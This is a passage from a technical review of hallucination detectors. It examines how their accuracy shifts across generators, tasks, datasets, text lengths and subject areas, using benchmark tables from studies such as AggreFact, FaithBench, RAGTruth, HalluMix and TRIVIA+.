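Tang and colleagues used AggreFact, a benchmark they built from nine datasets of news summaries, to measure how newer generators affect detectors. They sorted the summaries into three groups by the system that wrote them. The oldest group comes mostly from systems that predate the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The middle group comes from early Transformers such as GPT-2. The newest group comes from BART, PEGASUS and T5, which developers trained on large amounts of general text and then fine-tuned on summaries. All these systems are now outdated, but the comparison is still one of the most detailed of its kind.

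The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. QAFactEval generates questions about a summary and compares the answers in the summary with those in the article. QuestEval does the same, but also generates questions about the article. Of the two methods by Laban and colleagues, SummaC-ZS is the simpler one, and SummaC-Conv learns how to combine the entailment scores.

| Detector | CNN/DailyMail, oldest | CNN/DailyMail, middle | CNN/DailyMail, newest | XSum, oldest | XSum, middle | XSum, newest |
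|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | – | – | 73.1 |

On CNN/DailyMail, these five detectors lost about 10 points on average between the oldest and newest summarizers. Four ways of prompting ChatGPT to judge the summaries lost about 16 points. Tang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each group, so poorly chosen thresholds are unlikely to explain the drop.

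The groups come from different mixtures of datasets, which could explain part of the difference. Three of the nine datasets, FRANK, SummEval and Polytope, include CNN/DailyMail summaries from all three groups, which allows a comparison under the same labeling rules. Polytope has only 34 test summaries from the newest group, too few to be informative. On the other two, newer summaries were clearly harder for some detectors, but not for all. QAFactEval fell from 77.3% to 64.6% to 54.7% on FRANK, and from 81.4% to 74.0% to 65.2% on SummEval. SummaC-ZS also lost 12 to 15 points on each between the oldest and newest groups. But SummaC-Conv lost 13 points on FRANK and gained almost 3 on SummEval, and DAE hardly changed on FRANK.

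The choice of test summaries also affects which detector looks best. QAFactEval beat QuestEval by 15 points on the oldest CNN/DailyMail summaries but trailed it by 2 on the newest. About 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries come from the oldest systems, so an average over all of them would put QAFactEval ahead, 76% to 65%. A developer checking BART's output could pick the wrong detector by relying on that average.

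Chan and colleagues also concluded that older systems' errors are easier to recognize, but their evidence is weaker. Their detector's F1 was 48.6% on the oldest summaries and 35.1% on the newest, while its balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 65.5% and 64.1%. F1 may be lower on the newest summaries only because errors are rarer in them. The training data included summaries from all three periods, which may be why balanced accuracy fell less than it did on AggreFact.

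### Why XSum shows no decline

On XSum, four of the detectors can be compared across all three groups, and none did much worse on the newest summaries. QAFactEval even gained 5 points. (Tang and colleagues left out DAE's scores for the older XSum systems because it had trained on labeled summaries by those systems.)

One reason may be that the older and newest XSum summaries come from different datasets. All the older ones come from the dataset by Maynez and colleagues, and all the newest come from four others. The comparison therefore reflects differences between annotators and labeling rules as well as the age of the summarizer. Some scores were also already too low to fall much. SummaC-ZS scored 53.3% on the oldest XSum summaries, barely better than guessing.

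The older and newer summarizers may also differ less than their ages suggest. They all learned from XSum's reference summaries, most of which contain details that the article lacks, so even a better network can learn to make the same kind of mistake. Tang and colleagues found that about 70% of the errors on XSum were extrinsic in both older and newer systems.

DAE's results fit this explanation. Its training labels came from older XSum summarizers, yet it scored highest of the detectors on the newest ones, at 73.1%. On the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, it scored only 59.4%. The summarizer's training data seems to have mattered more than when it was built.

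Old detectors can even give a newer generator better scores. DAE gave GPT-3's XSum-style summaries an average probability of 0.64 of being factual, compared with 0.30 for BRIO's. As far as Goyal and colleagues knew, GPT-3 had not trained on XSum. It also stayed closer to the source on recent BBC articles, where 16% of the words in its summaries did not occur in the article, compared with 25% for BRIO.

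### FaithBench and its hard cases

AggreFact contains no summaries by general-purpose language models, and Tang and colleagues called for benchmarks that researchers would keep updating as generators improve. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains summaries by ten language models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The summaries came from a public leaderboard run by Vectara, which sells retrieval-augmented generation software.

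To save annotators' time, the researchers kept only passages for which five popular detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven annotators then marked hallucinations as "unwanted", "benign" (supported by general knowledge but not by the passage) or "questionable". The final benchmark has 660 summaries of 66 passages.

Detectors did little better than guessing. Vectara's own HHEM-2.1-Open had a balanced accuracy of 51.4%, and three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.5% and 55.0%. GPT-4-Turbo, prompted without examples, did best at 57.7%.

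The selection makes these scores hard to interpret. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, their average accuracy on it is either 60% or 40%, so the five were bound to do badly as a group. MiniCheck was not one of them, so its scores are better evidence, but it may do badly on the same passages for the same reasons. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings may not hold for ordinary summaries. Agreement between annotators on the labels was also sometimes no better than chance in the first round, and it rose only after they discussed their decisions.

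Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) offer a more useful comparison in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They ran the same detectors on FaithBench and on three datasets not filtered by detector disagreement: the newest part of AggreFact, the summaries in RAGTruth by models such as GPT-4 and Llama-2, and TofuEval's meeting summaries by models such as GPT-3.5. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent when each detector scores a whole summary at once.

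| Detector | AggreFact, newest | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| AlignScore-large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| TrueTeacher | 77.6 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |

Four of the five trained detectors scored 7 to 20 points lower on RAGTruth and TofuEval than on AggreFact. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B lost only about a point, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher on the language models' summaries. Size alone doesn't explain these differences, because TrueTeacher is larger than Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and lost 16 to 20 points. Training on newer text wasn't enough for HHEM-2.1-Open, a much smaller detector, which scored only 64.4% on RAGTruth even though its training data included part of that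 dataset.

Text length may explain some of the loss. When Tamber and colleagues split the summaries into single claims and scored each one, AlignScore-large rose from 52.8% to 67.9% on RAGTruth but gained only about a point on AggreFact. Many AggreFact summaries are one sentence long, while language models often write several sentences, so a small detector has more to check at once. Splitting doesn't always help, since it lowered Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's score on RAGTruth by 6 points.

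### Judging a summary with the help of other summaries

Tamber and colleagues' own method, FaithJudge, relies on FaithBench's ten labeled summaries of every passage. To assess one summary, they give a language model the passage and the other nine summaries with the annotators' labels. The labels show which words are wrong, what kind of error they contain and which part of the passage is relevant. The model then decides whether the tenth summary contains a hallucination.

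With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge had a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. Without the labeled examples, the same model reached at most 68.8%. The examples helped less on RAGTruth, which was not selected for difficulty, raising accuracy from 80.3% to 84.9% on summaries and from 81.6% to 85.4% on answers to questions.

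The method probably works because different generators get the same details wrong. If three models confuse two people in an article, the judge can use their labeled mistakes to check for the same confusion in a fourth summary. The judge found more hallucinations as Tamber and colleagues gave it more examples, which is consistent with this explanation.

FaithJudge suits a leaderboard, where new generators summarize a fixed set of articles, but it can't check a summary of an article that nobody has annotated. The ten generators in FaithBench are also from about the same period, so the experiment doesn't show whether labeled errors from old generators help find the errors of much newer ones.

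### Summaries by GPT-5

In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) took documents and summaries from FaithBench and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Annotators labeled all 2,044 sentences. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences contradicted the document or contained unsupported information, compared with 32% of Qwen3-8B's.

That difference alone would make flags on GPT-5's text less reliable. If a detector found 80% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean sentences in both models' text, its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) would be 79% on Qwen3-8B's text and 34% on GPT-5's.

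Real detectors found less than 80% of the errors. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which had done well on RAGTruth, found only 25.7%. Its balanced accuracy of 60.8% implies that it passed about 96% of the faithful sentences, so its main problem was missed errors rather than false alarms. Lynx, a fine-tuned detector with 70 billion parameters, found 38.7%, with a balanced accuracy of 66.1%. GPT-5, prompted without special training, found 71.0%, with a balanced accuracy of 82.5%.

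These scores cover all the generators together, so they don't show how well detectors did on GPT-5's sentences alone. The documents also come from FaithBench, whose creators picked them because detectors disagreed about their summaries. GPT-5 may also have had a small advantage as a detector, because Ding and colleagues rechecked many labels when it or one of four other models disagreed with them. That probably doesn't explain the gap of more than 20 points between GPT-5 and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B.

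GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. More recent studies have used much smaller generators, so there is little evidence on how trained detectors perform on text from the strongest models of late 2026.

### Errors that a generator repeats

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) shows that two generators answering the same questions can make errors that differ greatly in how hard they are to detect. The study examined a method that needs no training, which asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement between its answers as a sign of hallucination. The method fails when a model repeats its mistake. Asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" all three times, but the right answer is football.

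The share of errors that models repeated in this way ranged from 16% to 77%, depending on the model and dataset. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it was 77.4% for a model called LLaDA and 30.3% for one called Dream. The method was no better than guessing on repeated errors, with an AUROC of about 0.51 for both models. On varied errors, it reached 0.96 for LLaDA and 0.88 for Dream. The overall AUROC is the average of the two values, weighted by their shares of the errors:

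LLaDA: 0.774 × 0.51 + 0.226 × 0.96 ≈ 0.61

Dream: 0.303 × 0.51 + 0.697 × 0.88 ≈ 0.77

The method therefore looks much better on Dream, although it is slightly worse there at detecting the kind of varied error LLaDA makes. The questions can't explain the difference in shares. Of the 347 questions that both models got wrong, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream gave varying wrong answers on 181, and the reverse happened on only 17.

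Part of the gap between repeated and varied errors is circular, because Darshan and colleagues used agreement between answers both to sort the errors and to detect them. When they tried measures of variation that did not reuse the sorting rule, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29. For LLaDA and Dream only, they also trained classifiers on internal signals from a single answer. These classifiers also did worse on repeated errors in all six tests, by 0.04 to 0.16, although only four of the differences were statistically significant. A change in how consistently the generator errs can therefore affect even a trained detector that never compares answers.

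### Probes that read another model's text

Obeso and colleagues tested the effect of the generator more directly. They built a separate probe for each of five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (two Llama models, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). Besides the usual weights, the probes included low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers. They trained each probe on long answers by its own model, then tested it on answers by the other four, running that text through the probe's own model to get the activations.

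Changing the generator had little effect on detection. A probe's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. Changing the source of the training text also made little difference. When a probe on Mistral was trained on the smallest Llama model's answers instead of Mistral's own, its AUROC differed by at most 0.02.

These losses are much smaller than those on AggreFact or RAGTruth. All five generators answered the same kinds of prompt, and one procedure labeled all their answers, so the experiment avoids many of the differences that complicate the other comparisons. Some of the losses in those comparisons probably come from these differences rather than from the generators. But the five models are close in age, so the result doesn't show that a probe would stay accurate as generators improve over several years.

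Probes on larger models did better on every generator's text, and every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. The larger models' knowledge may not be the only reason their probes did better. Obeso and colleagues note that a larger model also has larger adapters, and so more trainable weights. The amount of training text also differed, with 8,000 long answers for each Llama model and 2,000 for each of the others.

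### Does the detector know too little?

Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models produce correct facts that a smaller model hasn't learned, so a probe on the smaller model can't recognize them as true. For example, if a 70-billion-parameter model correctly names the second author of an obscure paper, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model may wrongly flag the name as invented.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the probe on the largest model also did worse on its own model's text than on text from smaller models, even though the detector and generator were the same network and so had the same knowledge. A related explanation fits better, which is that a large model can correctly answer many questions that a small model gets wrong, so it can easily detect the small model's errors. Its own errors mostly concern facts it lacks or has learned wrongly. If so, the problem is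 missed errors rather than false alarms. AUROC combines the two, so the published scores can't show which is more common.

Noisy labels could produce the same pattern. In a test on rewritten Wikipedia text, the language model that labeled Obeso and colleagues' data wrongly marked 15.8% of correct names, dates and other details as hallucinated. At that rate, about 27% of the "hallucinated" labels would be wrong for a generator that gets 30% of its details wrong, and about 59% for a stronger generator that gets only 10% wrong. The real labels are probably more accurate, since the probes could hardly have reached an AUROC of about 0.9 otherwise. Still, label errors would make even a perfect detector score lower on the stronger generator.

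Knowing the relevant facts is also not enough by itself. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested detectors on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions about scientists. The model could often state the facts separately but still got the question that combined them wrong. Even when it knew the facts, three detectors that used its internal activations had AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.73. A method that compared the answers with complete profiles of the scientists reached 0.987 on the full set of questions. The paper notes that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because only that method had the profiles, but it shows how much easier detection becomes when the facts are available.

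A lack of world knowledge should matter much less when a source document is supplied, and Ding and colleagues' results support this. Their balanced accuracy scores exclude sentences that can only be verified with outside knowledge, yet Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B still missed about three quarters of the errors. Giving GPT-5 relevant web pages raised its balanced accuracy only from 82.5% to 83.6%. GPT-5's large lead on these sentences therefore probably comes from better reading of the document rather than more world knowledge. The "West Sussex" error can also be found using the article alone.

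Outside knowledge does matter for the roughly 9% of sentences that Ding and colleagues left out. In one example, an article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. The link is that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, and a detector without this information could flag a true statement. Such sentences may become more common with stronger generators, because GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 had the largest share of sentences that either needed outside knowledge or were ambiguous, at 16%.

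## From one task to another

A detector that has only checked news summaries may later have to check answers to questions or chat replies. Even if the same generator writes all of them, the kind of source and the typical mistakes change, and the rules for what counts as a mistake often change too.

### What a detector has to check in each task

In news summarization, the source is a whole article, and a typical error combines details that don't belong together. One article in CH-Wang and colleagues' data reported that forecasters first expected 13 to 20 named storms, including seven to 11 hurricanes, and later lowered this to 13 to 19 storms, including six to nine hurricanes. Llama-2-13B's summary gave "13 to 19 named storms including six to 11 hurricanes". Every number in the summary occurs in the article, so a detector has to find both forecasts and distinguish between them to catch the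 error.

In question answering with retrieved passages, the source is a few short texts, and most errors add something to them. In an example from Niu and colleagues, a recipe calls for stirring in onions, and the model writes "cooked onions". A rule that flags words missing from the source would catch this error but miss the one about hurricanes. A detector also has to flag claims that are plausible but not supported by the source. Niu and colleagues' annotators noted that about 29% of the spans they marked in answers might be true, compared with about 8% in summaries.

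In data-to-text writing, the source is a record of fields and values, and models often misread a field. If the entry for outdoor seating is "null", the record doesn't show whether the restaurant has any, but a model may write that it has none. Mistakes with null values account for 17.7% of the marked spans in RAGTruth's business descriptions, and for 59% of those in GPT-4's. Training on news articles doesn't teach a detector that "null" means "unknown", so it could easily treat it as "no".

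In dialogue, the source is the conversation so far, often with a fact the reply should use. CH-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B the fact that three consecutive strikes in bowling are a "turkey", and it replied, "Indeed, you have to get four consecutive strikes to get one." To catch this error, a detector has to use the conversation to link "one" to "turkey". It also has to allow for small talk. Under the annotation rules, the opinion "it is pretty hard" is acceptable if the rest of the reply uses the fact, but a reply with only that opinion is a hallucination. A detector that has learned from RAGTruth to flag any unsupported addition would probably flag the opinion in both cases.

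Some detectors can't process every format. CH-Wang and colleagues could not run DAE on restaurant records, because it checks grammatical links between words and a list of attributes has none. For another method, they first turned the records into sentences such as "This restaurant is a pub." *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) leaves out RAGTruth's data-to-text examples because their input isn't ordinary text.

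A detector can also do well on one task without learning a skill that another requires. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a fine-tuned classifier on HaluEval with and without the source text. Without it, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries and from 0.82 to 0.79 on dialogue, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on question answering. HaluEval's wrong answers are synthetic, and the classifier could recognize nearly all of them from the question and answer alone. A detector that has learned to ignore the source would have little chance of catching an error that can only be found by checking it.

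Which task is hardest also depends on the detector. That classifier did almost as well on summaries as on answers, but the methods in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), which run on ordinary processors, reached an AUROC of at most 0.574 on HaluEval's summaries, compared with 0.873 on its answers.

An overall score can hide such differences. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to check business descriptions, its F1 was 78.3%, far above its 45.6% on answers. But its recall was 100% and its precision was 64.3%. That precision is close to the share of descriptions that contain an error, so GPT-4-turbo must have flagged nearly all of them. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) therefore recommends reporting RAGTruth scores separately for each task.

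### Probes trained on one task and tested on another

CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on natural errors from each of their three tasks and tested them on all three. Every probe here had the same amount of training data, less than in the main experiment. The table gives F1 for whole responses. Each mixed probe was trained on equal amounts of data from the two tasks it was not tested on.

| Trained on | Tested on news summaries | Tested on conversation | Tested on restaurant descriptions |
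|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Conversation | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Mix of the two other tasks | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Tuned random guessing | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Probes trained on conversation or restaurant data mostly generalized to news summaries, scoring within 0.05 of the probe trained on news and far above guessing. CH-Wang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the probes don't generalize across tasks.

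The other two tasks fit the conclusion better. In conversation, flagging every reply would score 0.82, about the same as the probes from other tasks. On restaurant descriptions, the conversation probe only matched guessing, and the news probe scored 0.06. Unless almost all its flags were wrong, the news probe found only about 3% of the faulty descriptions. Its low score may be due only to a badly set threshold, which can't be determined from F1.

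CH-Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Each probe may have overfitted to peculiarities of its task or dataset, in which case training on many tasks could force it to find a signal the tasks share. Or there may be no signal that is consistent across tasks.

The results on news count against at least the strong form of the second explanation, because a probe trained on restaurant descriptions would be unlikely to reach 0.65 on news if the tasks had nothing in common. But much of what transfers could simply be the generator's uncertainty in its output, since flagging responses to which the generator gave a low average probability worked about as well as most of the transferred probes.

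The mixed probes are a weak test of the first explanation because they combined only two tasks and had no additional data. They scored at most 0.01 higher than the better of the two single-task probes. The labeling rules also differ between tasks, so even a probe that had found a common signal would lose points where the rules conflict. In the restaurant data, for example, "high prices" is an error if the record gives the price range as "more than £30", but the same paraphrase would probably count as correct in a news summary.

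In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) provide some evidence that doesn't depend on a threshold. They trained probes on RAGTruth, using the activations of a separate model that reads the finished response, and tested them on HaluEval. Across four such models, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on answers, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, so the probes must have learned something from its other tasks that also applies to dialogue. However, they did worst on HaluEval's summaries, although RAGTruth contains summaries too and the probes had scored 0.77 to 0.84 on those.

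### The same task in another dataset

Two datasets for the same task can differ as much as datasets for different tasks. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) tested detectors on three question-answering datasets. RAGTruth has questions about daily life, and people marked the errors. For their own dataset, RAGognize, they had a language model write questions about facts too recent for the generators to have learned in training. In half of the prompts, they withheld the passage with the answer and supplied only similar passages. Another language model marked the errors. The third dataset, HDM-Bench, also contains natural errors.

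The table gives AUROC for single tokens. A dagger marks scores on held-out data from a dataset used to train or tune the detector.

| Detector | RAGTruth answers | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect (large) | 0.956† | 0.610 | 0.690 |
| HDM-2-3B | 0.906† | 0.687 | 0.750† |
| Hallucination probes | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.764 |
| RAGognizer | 0.903 | 0.933† | 0.770 |

LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski's tagger) and HDM-2-3B both take only text as input. LettuceDetect was the best of the four detectors on RAGTruth, the only dataset it was trained on, and the worst on the other two datasets. HDM-2-3B's score was also about 0.22 lower on RAGognize than on RAGTruth.

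On whole responses, LettuceDetect's AUROC fell from 0.919 on RAGTruth to 0.658 on RAGognize, while that of a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck rose from 0.631 to 0.835, so RAGognize is not simply a harder dataset. The missing passages may partly explain these opposite changes. In RAGTruth, an unsupported phrase often sits in an answer that otherwise follows the passages. If the relevant passage is missing, the whole answer may be invented, yet it can share much of its wording with the similar passages. LettuceDetect had few such examples to learn from.

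Removing the source passage, an even larger change in format, reversed LettuceDetect's ranking of answers. The detector had learned to judge whether passages support an answer. Ridder and colleagues also tested detectors on questions about popular Wikipedia subjects. With a passage, LettuceDetect's AUROC was at least 0.935, whether or not the passage agreed with what models already knew. Without one, its AUROC was 0.31, so correct answers usually got higher hallucination scores than wrong ones.

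RAGognizer, Ridder and colleagues' own detector, is a language model with small trainable additions and a classifier that takes the model's activations as input. It generalized better to RAGTruth, scoring 0.903 without training on it. On HDM-Bench, it scored 0.770, hardly more than Obeso and colleagues' hallucination probes, which check names and dates without a source. The labels in RAGognize also call for some caution, because only one person checked them, on 100 samples.

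### Short answers and long summaries

Length can matter as much as the task. *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) compared seven detection systems on 6,500 examples, half of them hallucinated. The examples came from entailment datasets, question answering and summarization, with responses averaging 11, 32 and 174 tokens respectively.

The table gives accuracy in percent on all the data and on four of the 18 sources. SNLI contains short sentence pairs, and SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about short passages. The last two columns cover summaries of medical papers and government reports.

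| Detector | What it checks at once | All data | SNLI | SQuAD 2.0 | Medical papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | Sentence | 82.1 | 88.5 | 92.0 | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Sentence | 80.8 | 88.0 | 91.2 | 58.2 | 50.9 |
| Ragas Faithfulness | Claim | 78.7 | 85.8 | 89.2 | 69.5 | 70.3 |
| Lynx 8B | Whole response | 80.8 | 69.9 | 89.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 |
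| HHEM-2.1-Open | Whole response | 74.9 | 83.3 | 81.8 | 89.2 | 91.5 |
| Azure Groundedness | Not public | 78.4 | 86.9 | 91.2 | 61.5 | 50.0 |
| Vertex AI Grounding | Not public | 72.7 | 74.9 | 89.0 | 80.3 | 88.2 |

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and Lynx 8B have the same overall accuracy, but on government reports they are 43 points apart. A developer choosing between them would learn almost nothing from the overall figure. (Emery and colleagues work for Quotient AI, whose own system came first by about one point.)

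The two sentence-based systems found nearly all the hallucinated summaries, so their errors on summaries were mostly false alarms. If half of the government report summaries were hallucinated and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B caught all of them, its accuracy of 50.9% means it correctly accepted only about 2% of the faithful ones.

Emery and colleagues built the dataset in a way that exaggerates this contrast. They made hallucinated summaries by pairing a summary with an unrelated document, so a detector that compares whole texts only has to detect that the subjects differ. Its results on these examples are little evidence of whether Lynx 8B would detect one wrong figure in a government report. They also added ten irrelevant pieces of text to the source of each faithful example but not to the hallucinated ones, which could cause more false alarms. They assumed that human-written summaries are faithful,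 but Maynez and colleagues had found unsupported details in most of those in XSum, one of HalluMix's sources. Some of the apparent false alarms on XSum summaries may therefore be correct.

### How splitting a text causes errors

Some of the false alarms follow from the rule for combining scores. Quotient Detections and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flag a response if even one sentence looks unsupported. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct sentences, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance that it flags a correct response of n sentences is then

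1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a detector has a 5% chance of misjudging each sentence, and its errors are independent, the chance that it misjudges at least one is 30% for seven sentences and 64% for twenty. A detector that works well on one-sentence answers can therefore be almost useless on long summaries, even if it judges each sentence just as accurately.

It may also judge the sentences less accurately, because they depend on each other. CH-Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary about a speed skier that contains the sentence "He has now won the world record twice." A detector that receives only this sentence can't determine who "he" is. To address this problem, *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to rewrite sentences so that they made sense alone. GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of them, depending on the dataset.

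Splitting a response into separate claims can also hide errors. *CLATTER* (2025) gives the example of a source that mentions two people named Ann Jansson, a former footballer and a racewalker who won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. Suppose a response credits the footballer with the medal. A detector that splits it into "Ann Jansson is a former footballer" and "Ann Jansson won a medal" will find support for both claims, although the response is false.

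Developers split the source too, usually because it is too long for the detector. In the procedure that Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, describe, a program takes a summary sentence s and finds the K most similar sentences in the document. It adds the neighboring sentences to each, which gives K snippets d₁ to d_K. The detector M then scores how well each snippet supports s, and the program keeps the highest score:

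score(s) = max M(s, dₖ), for k = 1 to K

The program gives each sentence its highest score from any snippet, then averages the sentence scores, as in the simpler SummaC method. Using the highest score works if one snippet contains all the evidence. But if half the evidence is on page 2 and half on page 40, no snippet fully supports the sentence, and a correct statement can look like a hallucination.

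The opposite error occurs when a document corrects itself. Under CH-Wang and colleagues' rules, a summary that gives only the first hurricane forecast, 13 to 20 named storms, is a hallucination because the article later revises that forecast. But the snippet containing the first forecast supports the summary's sentence, and that snippet's high score decides the result.

Mujahid and colleagues tested six detectors on summaries of science fiction stories and court judgments, and on answers drawn from several computer science papers. They had GPT-4o rewrite the texts without changing whether the source supported them, so the scores should have stayed about the same. All six detectors' scores changed to some degree. The detectors were also less reliable for sentences that resembled many parts of the document, as a sentence summing up a whole chapter might. Longer snippets helped in some subject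 areas but not in all. The experiment measured how stable the scores were, not how often the detectors were right.

### Contexts above 5,000 characters

Length remains a problem even when the source is kept whole. Chen and colleagues divided the examples in TRIVIA+, their question-answering benchmark, by the length of the source text, which sometimes exceeds 90,000 characters. The table gives F1 scores. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other sampled answers, and the judges are language models instructed to check answers against the source.

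| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 | Drop from shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 | 0.221 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 | 0.231 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 | 0.194 |
| Judge without examples | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 | 0.091 |
| Judge with three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 | 0.117 |
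| Judge with an optimized prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 | 0.166 |

Most of the loss occurs on texts above 5,000 characters. The judges did slightly better on medium texts than on short ones. Another detector, ReDeEP, which uses a model's internal activations, could not process 14% to 22% of the responses because the texts were too long.

Fine-tuned Mistral-7B, the only detector in the table with weights trained on TRIVIA+, had the second-largest drop. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues left the longest 16% of examples out of its training. They also set the thresholds for this detector and SelfCheckGPT to maximize F1 on the test set, so both detectors' scores are somewhat inflated.

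Length may not explain the whole drop. Chen and colleagues drew the questions from five datasets, so the longer texts may also differ in subject and kind of question. F1 also depends on how common errors are, which they don't report separately for each length. A detector that finds 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers has an F1 of 0.74 if 35% of the answers contain an error, but only 0.62 if 20% do. That difference is larger than the drop for the judge without examples. In RAGTruth, the number of errors per response rose with the length of the source for summaries but hardly changed for answers, although RAGTruth's passages are much shorter than the longest texts in TRIVIA+.

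The labels may also be less reliable for long texts. Chen and colleagues suspect that length is one reason their individual annotators made so many mistakes.

Detectors that read the whole text did well on long summaries in HalluMix, but the judges and the fine-tuned model did worse on long sources in TRIVIA+. The kind of error probably explains most of this difference. A summary paired with the wrong document is easy to recognize at any length, but to catch a natural error, a detector may have to find one relevant sentence among hundreds. The TRIVIA+ results are the better guide for a developer whose users will submit long documents.

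## From one subject area or language to another

A detector can also fail when the task stays the same and only the subject changes, for example from general knowledge to medicine or law. A change of language causes similar problems.

### What changes with the subject

Suppose a cardiology guideline states that doctors "should consider" a drug if a patient's heart pumps out 35% or less of the blood in its main chamber with each beat, and a model writes that the guideline "recommends" the drug at 40% or less. A detector trained on news could easily pass the claim, because nearly all the wording matches and the two verbs often mean much the same in a news story. In a guideline, "should consider" usually marks a weaker recommendation than "recommends", and the new threshold would extend the treatment to more patients. Similarly, if a bill says that an agency "may" inspect a factory, a summary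 that says it "must" turns a power into a duty.

The same detector could also flag correct claims. If the source names apixaban and the answer mentions an anticoagulant, a detector trained on little medical text may flag the answer because it fails to identify apixaban as an anticoagulant.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks answers claim by claim against European cardiology guidelines. Only 45% to 51% of the claims its verifier rejected were true hallucinations, and most rejections were for wording that changed a threshold or the scope of a statement. Two independent verifiers agreed only moderately with each other.

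Extra medical training doesn't necessarily help a model recognize invalid medical claims. In *MedScore* (2025), a language model fine-tuned for medicine accepted most of the invalid claims in medical answers as true, while GPT-4o, a general model, rejected more of them. Both models judged the claims using only their internal knowledge, and neither was a trained detector.

### News, bills and medical papers

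*Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compared text-only detectors across three fields. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model from Google, each summarized 50 news articles, 50 US bills and 50 medical papers. Linguists, attorneys and doctors marked the summary sentences the source did not support.

The table gives the rank correlation between each detector's scores and the experts' judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The last row uses the share of three-word sequences in the summary that also occur in the source, instead of a detector's score.

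| Score | News | Bills | Medical papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| QuestEval | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Copied wording | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

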